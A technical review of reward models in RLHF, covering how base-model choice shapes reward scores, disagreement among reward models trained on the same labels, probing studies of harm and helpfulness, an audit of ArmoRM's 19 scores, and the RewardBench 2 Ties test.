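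The two vocabularies share 85,517 tokens. Of these, "Freedom" had the highest score going from the small Gemma to the small Llama, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 1 to 70 billion parameters and a Gemma 2 model with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap between their scores mostly grew with model size. These results all come from a single prompt about the greatest thing ever, but they show that the pattern is not limited to the two smallest models.

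### Training two reward models on the same labels

To test whether the differences between base models caused the matching differences between reward models, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same loss, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. They trained some Gemma and Llama pairs on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork set, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preference pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and scored the whole vocabulary with it.

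In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. The labels moved the two models closer together. Between the first and last saved copies, the Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

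Training kept reordering the vocabulary after the gap between the two models had roughly settled. At step 4,000 of 9,578, Kendall's τ between the Llama-based model's ranking and its own final ranking was about 0.75, which means that about one pair of tokens in eight would still change order before the end.

More data helped, and its source made little difference. In these runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap between Gemma and Llama, more than the whole Skywork set contains.

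That number doesn't apply to other base models. The researchers also trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and these leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. The lean didn't shrink during training on the Skywork data, and may have grown. After training on 106,000 pairs, the Qwen-based model still differed from the other two.

The gap was also clear in Ray2333's two models, which were trained on more than 630,000 pairs before a further round on the Skywork data. But Christian and colleagues point out a confound. Ray2333's method keeps the layer that the base model uses to predict words and adds a penalty that preserves the model's ability to write text, which could also preserve whatever leanings come with that ability. The gap can therefore survive 630,000 pairs under this method, but it might not survive ordinary training on as many.

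The controlled experiment has limits. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Training every weight might erase more of the base model, but they didn't compare the two methods. They also fixed the random seed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the gap would vary between runs. The gap pointed the same way in the public models and in the base models' own probabilities, so chance is unlikely to explain its direction, though its exact size is less certain. They didn't survey people either, so the study can't show whether Gemma's order or Llama's is closer to what any group of raters wants.

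### How one set of labels gives two answers

The network inside a reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a hidden representation, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The new scoring layer has a list of weights of the same length, and it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the score. The weights define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the score depends on how far the answer lies along that direction (its projection). Training on preference pairs sets this direction, but where an answer lies in the space depends on the base model, at least initially.

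Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what a single training step does to the score of an answer that isn't in the data. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the change is

Δr(unseen) = η · g · ⟨ h(unseen), h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩

The h terms are hidden representations, and the angle brackets denote dot products. The step size is η, and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so pairs it already gets right have little effect. The unseen answer's score rises if its representation has a larger dot product with the chosen answer's representation than with the rejected answer's. The unseen answer enters the formula only through its representation, so its score can rise with one base model and fall with another that represents it differently.

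An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen unnoticed. Take two base models, A and B, and a dataset in which raters chose careful answers over careless ones and the words "love" and "freedom" never appear. After training, the weights in both reward models have length 2. Careful answers have a projection of 1 onto the weights, and careless ones a projection of 0. Both reward models therefore score careful answers higher by 2, predict that 88% of raters will prefer them, and have a loss of 0.13. More pairs of this kind would not reveal a difference between the two models.

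| Base model | Projection of "love" | Projection of "freedom" | Score of "love" | Score of "freedom" | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |

The first reward model predicts that 65% of raters would prefer "love" to "freedom", and the second predicts 35%. If developers train two copies of the same policy, one on each reward model, with β at 0.1, training with the first multiplies the odds of "love" over "freedom" by about 400 and training with the second divides them by about 400. The odds in the two finished policies then differ by a factor of about 160,000, and none of that difference comes from the raters.

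The formula also suggests that labels directly comparing the traits in question would close such a gap. When raters choose between an answer about closeness and one about independence, the difference between the two representations enters the sum and turns the direction toward the preferred answer in both reward models. Ten thousand more pairs of careful and careless answers might barely change the gap. Perhaps 100,000 pairs helped because a set that large contains more comparisons that happen to involve agency and communion. One could test this by adding a few hundred targeted pairs to one training run and the same number of random pairs to another.

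The formula leaves out changes to the hidden representations, which real training usually causes. Razin and colleagues allowed these changes in their experiments, and the predictions still held. In one experiment they wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained reward models to favour agreement, then tested them on reworded answers. Reward models with a scoring layer ranked the reworded answers perfectly, whichever of four base models they started from. So base models often represent the same answers as similar, in which case the choice of base model makes no difference. The choice is likely to cause trouble only where base models differ in which answers they represent as similar.

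In the same test, models that used the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization ranked only about 2% of the reworded pairs correctly. Those models started from the same base models and learned from the same labels, so how developers compute the reward can matter as much as the base model.

This explanation doesn't show how the lean gets from the base model's predictions to the reward model's scores. A base model predicts "love" from its representation of the prompt, before the answer exists. The scoring layer reads the representation after "love" has been added to the prompt. The formula doesn't require a word with high probability under the base model to have a larger projection. Christian and colleagues found that high probability and larger projections go together for agency and communion, but they leave the question of how this happens to future work.

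### Five copies that differ only by chance

Reward models can diverge even when their base models, unlike Gemma and Llama, share a developer and a source of training text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five copies of a given size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. From each copy, the researchers trained five reward models, again with different seeds, which made 25 for each size and task.

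The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used each one to pick the best of several new summaries written by a policy. The table shows how often two of these reward models picked the same summary.

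| Summaries to choose from | Same pretrained copy | Different pretrained copies | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Pretraining clearly matters, but the first column shows that it isn't the only influence. In an idealised case with fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the scoring layer ends up pointing in the same direction whatever its starting weights. Two reward models from one pretrained copy would then always agree. Here they chose different summaries from a set of 16 in 43% of cases, so chance events during preference training also have an effect.

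Because the reward models disagree, outputs chosen by one of them improve more on that model's scores than on the others'. When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21, while the average score from reward models trained from other pretrained copies rose by only 1.68. Agreement between reward models fell further when the researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small.

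Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that pretraining determines part of what preference pairs leave open, but they didn't describe what it contributes. Christian and colleagues found in 2026 that differences between families of base models follow a recognisable theme that recurs across sizes, and a developer could check for it before training anything. The 2023 study has better evidence about practical effects because it used summaries and dialogue and trained policies on its reward models, whereas Christian and colleagues used single words and trained no policies.

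In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that the base model also influences trained policies. They trained policies from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using two preference datasets and two training methods in every combination. They then asked each policy what a speaker would say in situations such as talking to a friend whose cake deserved one star out of five. They used the answers to estimate how much weight the policy put on being informative, on being kind and on how the speaker comes across. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The Qwen policies put more weight on being informative than the Llama policies did, and the choice of dataset affected both but didn't close the gap. The one exception was under reinforcement learning, where the balance between candour and kindness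 that the speaker tries to project ended up about the same in all the policies.

In that study, the base model was the policy's starting point, and the reinforcement learning runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM. Ordinarily, a lean could enter through both the policy and the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF works better when the two share a base model, and suggests that a familiar style may be part of the reason. A developer who followed those findings and used Llama for both would start with a policy that leans towards "freedom" and train it on scores that lean the same way. The penalty for moving away from the starting model would not prevent this, because the starting model already has the lean.

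### What agreement between models is worth

If two reward models fit the same labels equally well but rank two kinds of answer in opposite orders, the labels didn't determine the order, and at most one of the models can match the majority of any given group of people. Auditors can find such disagreements without collecting new ratings, which makes them a useful warning sign and a good way to decide which answers to show people first.

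Disagreement between two reward models trained on the same ratings doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether the fault has anything to do with values. One base model may just produce a worse reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data. Replacing Llama 3 with the best alternative of similar size raised RewardBench scores by 3 to 14%. If a weaker model misreads a long answer about tax law, its disagreement with a stronger one is little evidence of what raters left open.

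Averaging several reward models removes some of their peculiarities. Eisenstein and colleagues used the average score of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with ordinary output. The larger model rated the chosen summaries higher 90.0% of the time when the five reward models were built on separately pretrained copies of the base model, 87.3% when they were built on the same copy, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice.

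But averaging reward models can't remove a tendency they all share, and they may share it for reasons unrelated to what people want. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of the chosen answers contained a list, and so did about 8% of the rejected ones. Yet when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on five reward models, each built from a separately pretrained copy, three of the policies came to write lists in roughly half their answers, and so did a policy trained on the five together. Several of the reward models had learned to reward lists from data in which raters showed no preference for them.

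Reward models can also agree because they share the same arithmetic. Reward models built on many different base models could all fit the votes on the refusal, the insult and the danger and return the same 83%, whichever population cast those votes.

A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection. In that study, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The overlap may be easier to see among reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues found that half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on a Llama 3 model.

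Choosing models from different families only slightly reduces how often they accept the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 language models from five families on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Some overlap comes from the error rates alone. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept 4% even when their errors are independent. At those error rates, a correlation of 0.36 raises the overlap to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. A more accurate second model can therefore reduce the overlap more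 than a less related one.

Unlike those claims, the choice between "love" and "freedom" has no correct answer, so the percentages don't transfer to reward models. But counting models as if they were witnesses is still a problem. Gemma and Qwen lean towards communion and Llama towards agency, so a vote among the three would favour communion by two to one. That result would depend on which three companies' models were compared.

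## Kinds and degrees of harm and helpfulness inside a reward model

A reward model's scores show which answer it ranks higher, but not which differences between answers its network represents. The network may represent a difference between two kinds of answer and still give both the same score. It may also blur two qualities that raters judged separately. One group of researchers trained probes on nearly thirty public reward models to look for represented differences. The evidence on blurring comes mostly from a single reward model that gives every answer 19 named scores.

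### Reading harm from a frozen network

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a set of tests for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze a reward model's weights, feed it a prompt and an answer, and take the hidden representation that would normally go to the scoring layer. They then train a probe to predict the label that annotators gave the answer. The probe has one list of weights for each possible label, and its prediction is the label whose weights give the largest dot product with the representation. They train each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and report its accuracy on about 1,000 others.

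The harm labels come from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 265,000 questions with answers that people and an AI model labelled together. Minor harm is short-lived, and the person affected recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and may hurt individuals badly. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and often affects whole groups. MRMBench merges these levels in two ways.

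| Original level | Two-way test | Three-way test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harmless | Harmless |
| Minor | Harmful | Minorly harmful |
| Moderate | Harmful | Harmful |
| Severe | Harmful | Harmful |

Huo and colleagues merged levels of harm to create an easy test and a hard one, and to keep the classes from being too unequal in size. As a result, neither test separates moderate from severe harm, so an answer that could injure one person counts the same as one that could kill thousands. They similarly merged the 0-to-4 ratings in HelpSteer, a helpfulness dataset, for the other five qualities.

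The table gives the percentage of answers that the harmlessness probes labelled correctly. Each row compares a reward model with the baseline the researchers list for its size.

| Baseline | Two-way | Three-way | Reward model | Two-way | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.4 | 75.6 | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 72.2 | FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM | 83.2 | 81.4 |
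| Gemma-2-27B | 70.2 | 65.2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 87.2 | 82.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 78.1 | 73.1 | UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.7 | 68.4 | RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 45.5 |

### What was there already, and what training changed

Much of the distinction between harmful and harmless answers seems to exist before reward model training. In the three-way training data, 54.5% of the answers are harmful to some degree, so a probe that labeled every answer harmful would be right about that often. Every baseline in the table is much more accurate than that.

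The Llama baselines don't cleanly show what models are like before preference training, though. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 on answers that a reward model had ranked highly, so those baselines had already learned from preferences indirectly. The two Gemma baselines are better evidence because they are plain pretrained models, and they reach about 70%. But the appendix of the MRMBench paper describes the baselines as not trained on preference data, while the main text describes them as reward models trained on it. The published version, *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), repeats the main text's description. If that description is right, every model in the table had some preference training.

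Preference training can sharpen the distinction. The GPM model gains 10.5 points over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, far more than chance would produce on 1,000 test answers, and the Skywork model gains 17 points over Gemma. But the Skywork data include some safety pairs, so raters or their AI stand-ins had directly labelled harm in that model's training data. Researchers need to check any reward model's training data for such labels before treating its ability to distinguish harm as extrapolation.

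UltraRM-13B looks like the opposite case, in which preference training erased a distinction that the baseline had. Its probe scored exactly 54.5%, as did the probes for RM-Gemma-2B and an older model, hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b. The three scores are identical and match that of a constant guess, which suggests that the probes gave every answer the same label.

Missing harm labels could explain UltraRM's behavior. Its developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback, whose ratings cover instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harm. The older model is evidence against this explanation, because its name indicates that it was trained on HH-RLHF, where raters judged roughly a quarter of the pairs on harm.

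The problem may lie in how the probes were trained. Each one makes a single pass through its data in batches of 128, or about 95 updates, with a learning rate of at most 0.00005. With the optimisers commonly used for language models, each weight could then move by only about 0.005, which may not be enough for some networks.

A probe can miss information that a reward model holds. RM-Mistral-7B scores 67.3% on the two-way test and 79.3% on the supposedly harder three-way test. Merging two of the three classes turns three-way answers into two-way answers, and it never makes a right answer wrong. The model therefore holds enough information to score at least 79.3% on the two-way test, but the two-way probe didn't detect it. UltraRM may have lost the distinction, or it may hold it in a form that the probe couldn't learn to detect in 95 small updates. Training a probe for longer, on both UltraRM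 and the exact model that its developers started from, would show which.

The method does better on one accidental check. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 scores, uses the network inside FsfairX without changing it, so probes should find the same information in both. Their results agree to the decimal for all six qualities on the three-way tests, and differ by at most 1.5 points on the two-way tests. Differences of that size between other models probably mean little.

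### Degrees of harm, and kinds of helpfulness

In the three-way test, only 950 of about 12,260 training answers (8%) are labeled "minorly harmful". If the test answers have a similar mix, a probe that never used that label could still score 92%, so GPM's 87.3% doesn't show that its network distinguishes minor harm from worse harm. Accuracy on the minor class alone would show this, but the benchmark reports only overall accuracy.

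Minor harm is hard to detect even with direct supervision. Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on the severity labels themselves, and it identified 47% of minor harms, compared with 85% of moderate ones and 64% of severe ones. Part of the difficulty presumably lies in the labels, since annotators will draw the line between slight harm and none in different places.

The evidence on kinds of helpfulness is weaker still, because many of the probes seem to have made constant guesses. RM-Gemma-2B scores 71.7% on helpfulness in both tests. The "helpful" class has the same members in both, so a probe that always answered "helpful" would get these same two scores. Eleven reward models score exactly 90.9% on the two-way complexity test. RM-Gemma-2B averages 74.4% over the six two-way tests, ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 71.8%, although its probes may have given every answer in a test the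 same label.

A few reward models do better than a constant guess on helpfulness. One is URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which scores 74.7%, but its developer had trained it on human ratings of these same qualities, so here too human raters had made the distinction.

Huo and colleagues come closest to testing a distinction that raters didn't label when they extend the benchmark to fairness and ethics. They asked GPT-4o to label answers from *PKU-SafeRLHF* as fair or unfair, and as ethical or unethical, then trained probes on eight reward models. The probes were 76% to 82% accurate for fairness and 70% to 76% accurate for ethics. Few preference datasets label fairness separately, so the reward models may have learned it from other labels or from pretraining. But the researchers don't give results for untuned models on fairness or ethics. Unfair answers in a dataset about harm are also often harmful in other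 ways, so a probe could do well by detecting harm in general.

### Information the score can ignore

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the representation. Suppose a network describes each answer with two numbers, one for how objectionable it is and one for how physically dangerous. The insulting answer from the earlier example is (1, 0) and the dangerous answer is (1, 1). A scoring layer with weights (−1, 0) gives both answers −1. A scoring layer with weights (−1, −1.56) gives the insult −1 and the danger −2.56, matching that example's reward gap of 1.56. A probe that reads the second number separates the two answers perfectly in both reward models, though only the second model scores them differently.

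There is a simple way to check. The score is a dot product, so moving a representation a distance a along the probe's direction v changes the score by

Δr = a · ⟨ w, v ⟩

where w is the scoring layer's list of weights. If the dot product of w and v is near zero, the score ignores whatever the probe reads. Researchers can also swap parts of the network's internal activity between two answers and measure how far the score moves, which tests earlier layers as well. Probe accuracy, the main result in MRMBench, can't replace either test.

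Another difficulty is that the probe's input includes the prompt as well as the answer. Ji and colleagues had a language model write most of the prompts separately for each category of harm, and asked it for prompts that ranged from minor to severe. The prompt's wording may therefore predict the label fairly well, whatever the answer says. A reward model might well represent how dangerous a prompt is, but anything that depends only on the prompt has no effect on which answer gets the higher reward. One could check for this by training a probe on the prompts alone, or by testing the original probe on two answers to the same prompt that have different harm labels.

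Huo and colleagues also wanted to know which qualities a reward model relies on for a given score, and they propose a method called inference-time probing. For each quality, they group a set of labelled answers into clusters and find the centre of each cluster in the space of representations. For a new answer, they measure the distance to every centre:

d = ‖ h(x, y) − c ‖

where h(x, y) is the new answer's representation and c is the centre of a cluster. They interpret a short distance to a harmlessness cluster as a sign that the score depends heavily on harmlessness. An answer to "How to make a pipe bomb?", for example, lies close to the harmlessness clusters.

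This interpretation goes too far. The formula doesn't include the scoring layer's weights, so setting them all to zero or reversing their signs wouldn't change any of the distances. The method shows which labelled answers a new answer resembles. The pipe bomb example lies near other answers about harmful requests, as expected, but that doesn't show how harm affects its score.

Distance can also flag answers unlike anything the researchers had labelled. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning and threw out each answer whose nearest cluster centre was more than 140 away, on the theory that its score was less trustworthy. The policy's answers beat those of the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training. Throwing out the same number of answers at random gave only 54.3%, so the improvement depended on which answers they removed. A stricter limit of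 100 discarded nearly half the answers and helped less.

Huo and colleagues give another reason to think probe results matter. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and then trained a policy on each. The more accurately a probe detected a quality in a reward model, the better the resulting policy tended to do on that quality, with correlations above 0.8 for all six qualities. But a larger network and more data could improve both the probe's accuracy and the policy without one causing the other. The experiment supports using probes to choose between similar reward models, though it doesn't show that the score uses what the probe finds.

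### Nineteen scores with names

Probes test for distinctions that may be present in a reward model without showing in its score. ArmoRM can be used to study the reverse failure, in which people made a distinction and the reward model blurs it. Wang and colleagues froze FsfairX, an already trained Bradley-Terry reward model, and trained a linear layer on it to predict 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets. Each of the 19 scores is in effect a probe. A small gating network sets how much each score counts based on the prompt, so that safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. The final score is the weighted sum. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX.

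The developers ran into blurring themselves. Most of the scores turned out to be highly correlated with the score for verbosity, so an answer could look more helpful or more honest just by being longer. They corrected each score before combining them:

adjusted score = score − λ · verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each score so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Some correlation may remain on other data.

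The names of the scores are also a poor guide to what affects the total. In the model's documentation, Wang and colleagues work through a request for synonyms of "beautiful", in which the largest weight, 0.199, goes to the score for the complexity of computer code.

In 2026, a single author posted an audit of the 19 scores to a public forum. The forum's software rejected the post under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The numbers may still be right, but they need more checking than a published paper's would.

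The audit first scored both answers in 800 pairs from HH-RLHF and compared the scores. Of the 171 possible pairings of scores, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7. Safety and honesty correlated at 0.863, helpfulness and correctness at 0.943, and complexity and verbosity at 0.773. These correlations suggest blurring, but two scores can also correlate because the qualities themselves do. An answer with false medical advice, for example, is both incorrect and unhelpful. To show blurring, the audit would have to find that the scores correlate more strongly than people's own ratings of the same answers, and it doesn't make that comparison.

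The paper attributes the correlations between scores to the model's representations. The lists of weights for different scores are nearly perpendicular, and how closely two lists align accounts for only 28% of the variation in how closely their scores correlate. Scores with perpendicular weights can still correlate. If one score depends only on the first number in a representation and another only on the second, their weights are perpendicular, but the scores will rise together if the two numbers do.

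The author traces it further back, to Llama's pretraining data, but doesn't test this. The network had also had Bradley-Terry training, which rewards it for sorting answers along a single scale from worse to better, and that training might itself make separate qualities more correlated. Fitting the same 19 ratings to the original Llama model and comparing the correlations would distinguish the two explanations.

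### Did the scores fail, or the test?

The audit's main experiment measured how often each score was higher for the answer that raters chose. A score passed if this happened in at least 65% of pairs and it met some further statistical conditions. Of the 19 scores, 1 passed on HH-RLHF, 17 passed on the pairs in RewardBench, and 18 passed on pairs made from HelpSteer2, a newer set of human ratings.

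According to the audit's summary, the first result was that only one score predicted choices better than chance, but the audit's own numbers don't match this. With 800 pairs, anything above about 54% is unlikely to be luck, and the scores for depth (61.3%), truthfulness (59.9%) and honesty (56.8%) are all above that, though they fell short of a higher threshold.

A closer test used targeted pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. In each pair, the ratings for one quality differ by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale, and the ratings for the other four differ by at most 1. The table shows how often each score was higher for the answer with the higher rating or, for HH-RLHF, the chosen answer.

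| Score | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.390 | 0.578 | 0.950 |
| Complexity | 0.380 | 0.605 | 0.857 |
| Coherence | 0.469 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| Correctness | 0.445 | 0.643 | 0.645 |
| Helpfulness | 0.429 | 0.652 | 0.670 |

The author concludes that the scores were sound and that the failure on HH-RLHF came from the way they were measured. For verbosity this is clearly right. Nobody asked the HH-RLHF raters to choose the wordier answer, so 0.390 means only that they tended to choose the less wordy one. When the pairs do differ in wordiness, the score identifies the wordier answer 95% of the time. The result for complexity looks similar, but it is based on only 35 targeted pairs, and the author's margin of error runs from 0.74 to 0.97.

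The conclusion is much less convincing for helpfulness. The targeted pairs contain large differences, such as an answer rated 4 beside one rated 2, and the score still ranks a third of them wrongly. Targeting also didn't help much, since accuracy was 0.652 on ordinary pairs from the same dataset. Most of the improvement over HH-RLHF came with the change of dataset. ArmoRM had trained on the original HelpSteer, which rates the same five qualities on the same scale, so HelpSteer2 is new data but very similar to what ArmoRM had already seen. A helpfulness score that works on familiar data and drops below chance elsewhere has a real weakness, since a policy in training will keep producing unfamiliar answers.

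Two features of the HH-RLHF test could account for part of that drop, and both are easy to check. First, the audit used the first 800 pairs in the file, not a random sample. If the file stores the harmlessness pairs first, most of those raters were choosing the less harmful answer, often a refusal, and a working helpfulness score should favor the other answer. Second, the audit used the 19 scores before the correction for verbosity. If most of the scores rise with length and the raters mostly chose shorter answers, many scores would fall below chance together, as they did. The first explanation would account for the helpfulness result but not for the safety score's 0.520. The second would mean that the raw scores partly reflect length and that ArmoRM's final score partly corrects for it.

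On the 200 pairs chosen to vary helpfulness, the safety score picked the more helpful answer 71.0% of the time (142 pairs), and the helpfulness score picked it 67.0% of the time (134 pairs). This is less worrying than it sounds, because chance could easily produce a difference that small. HelpSteer2 also doesn't rate safety, so nothing held it constant within the pairs, and the more helpful answer could also score a point higher on correctness. The more helpful answer may therefore often have been more truthful and careful too.

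The score the audit calls "safety" may not be ArmoRM's safety score. The audit reports scores for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but none of these are among the 19 ratings listed in ArmoRM's documentation. The list has only one rating about harm, a safe-or-unsafe label from a dataset called BeaverTails, while the audit reports separate scores for safety and harmlessness. At least some of the audit's names must therefore be wrong. The five HelpSteer scores are probably named correctly, since the verbosity and complexity scores respond so strongly to those qualities. Someone should check which ratings the "safety" and "honesty" scores represent before relying on the correlation of 0.863 between them or the comparison between safety and helpfulness.

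Studies that trained several models give better evidence that a single score can blur distinctions people make. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness, or both, and the models trained for both often did worse than those trained for one. They also found some neurons in the models associated with helpfulness and others associated with harmlessness.

Ji and colleagues collected two kinds of labels for the same questions and answers. Some raters made a single overall choice that traded helpfulness against harm, while others judged the two separately. Policies trained on the separate judgements, using one model for each, beat their starting models more often on both qualities than policies trained on the overall choices. For the policy built on Llama 3, the win rate for harmlessness was 92.5% with separate judgements and 86.8% with overall choices, and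 the win rates for helpfulness were 87.8% and 82.5%. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also trained on the separate judgements with a different algorithm, which tries to keep harm within a limit.

### Kinds of harm that nobody ranked

The model that Ji and colleagues trained on the harm judgements is the closest thing to a test of the insult and the danger. They call it a cost model, and a higher score means more harm. It learned from two kinds of label, one marking which answer in a pair was more harmful and the other marking whether each answer was harmful at all. Training on the second kind pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. This removes the free constant that ordinary preference pairs leave in the scores for each prompt, so it is reasonable to compare answers to different questions.

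The researchers then asked people to grade the safety of individual answers, and compared the grades with the cost scores. The scores rose steadily as people judged answers less safe, and zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the grading scale puts the boundary between unsafe and safe. The cost model had not been trained on those grades. It had extrapolated from comparisons within each question and a yes-or-no label to degrees of harm that people broadly agreed with across questions, at least on average and for annotators following similar guidelines.

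Kinds of harm are a separate question from degrees of harm, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether a reward model ranks kinds of harm as people would when its raters never ranked them. MRMBench measures harm as a single quality, and Huo and colleagues leave finer subtypes, such as harms specific to a religion or culture, to later work. The ArmoRM audit has at most one or two scores for harm of any kind.

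*PKU-SafeRLHF* has most of the material for such a test. Its 19 categories include insulting behaviour and physical harm, each with severity levels. A researcher could compare the cost model's average scores for the two categories at the same level, then ask people to compare matched answers. The categories overlap, and Ji and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed about which one applied, so the researcher would need to choose clear cases. Two answers to one question can also fall into different categories, so the researcher would have to count the training pairs that compare an insulting answer with a physically dangerous one. If there were enough of these pairs, the raters had already ranked the two kinds of harm.

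## Answers that raters call equal or disagree about

When raters call two answers equal, or split evenly between them, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a reward gap of zero, but reward models almost never produce a gap of exactly zero. Ordinary preference data contain only wins and losses, so every label trains the model to score one answer above the other. The resulting gap may be harmless, or it may determine which answer users see.

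### Naming a colour of the rainbow

The Ties test in *RewardBench 2* covers questions whose right answers are indisputable. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand, with some help from AI models. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring one right answer much higher than another.

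For each prompt, a reward model passes an accuracy check if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. It passes a margin check if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Accuracy makes up 60% of the final score and margin 40%, according to *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

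Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.1, "green" 2.9 and "indigo" 1.8, while the best wrong answer, "pink", gets 1.2. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the model passes on accuracy. But the gap between "indigo" and "pink" (0.6) is smaller than the gap between "red" and "indigo" (1.3), so the model fails on margin and gets a score of 0.6 for the prompt.

Malik and colleagues included the margin check because they wanted RLHF to push the policy more strongly towards correct answers than towards fewer kinds of correct answer. The formula for the best possible policy shows why this matters. The table assumes a β of 0.5 and a policy that initially gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time.

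| Answer | Score | Share before training | Share after training | Share after training if "indigo" had scored 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.1 | 25% | 57% | 47% |
| Green | 2.9 | 25% | 38% | 31% |
| Indigo | 1.8 | 25% | 4% | 21% |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.2 | 25% | 1% | 1% |

Training on the original scores nearly eliminates the wrong answer and one of the right ones. It multiplies the odds of "red" over "indigo" by about 13, but the odds of "indigo" over "pink" by only 3.3. If "indigo" scored 2.7, the reward model would pass both checks and the policy would keep all three colours.

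The 2025 results include both reward models and language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

| Model | Average over all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (judge) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 75.4 | 67.2 |
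| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 67.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 76.5 |

The best model overall scores well below the best model on Ties. Language models used as judges may have an advantage on Ties, because they often give several answers the same rating when scoring from 1 to 10. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score suggests that a coarse scale isn't enough to do well.

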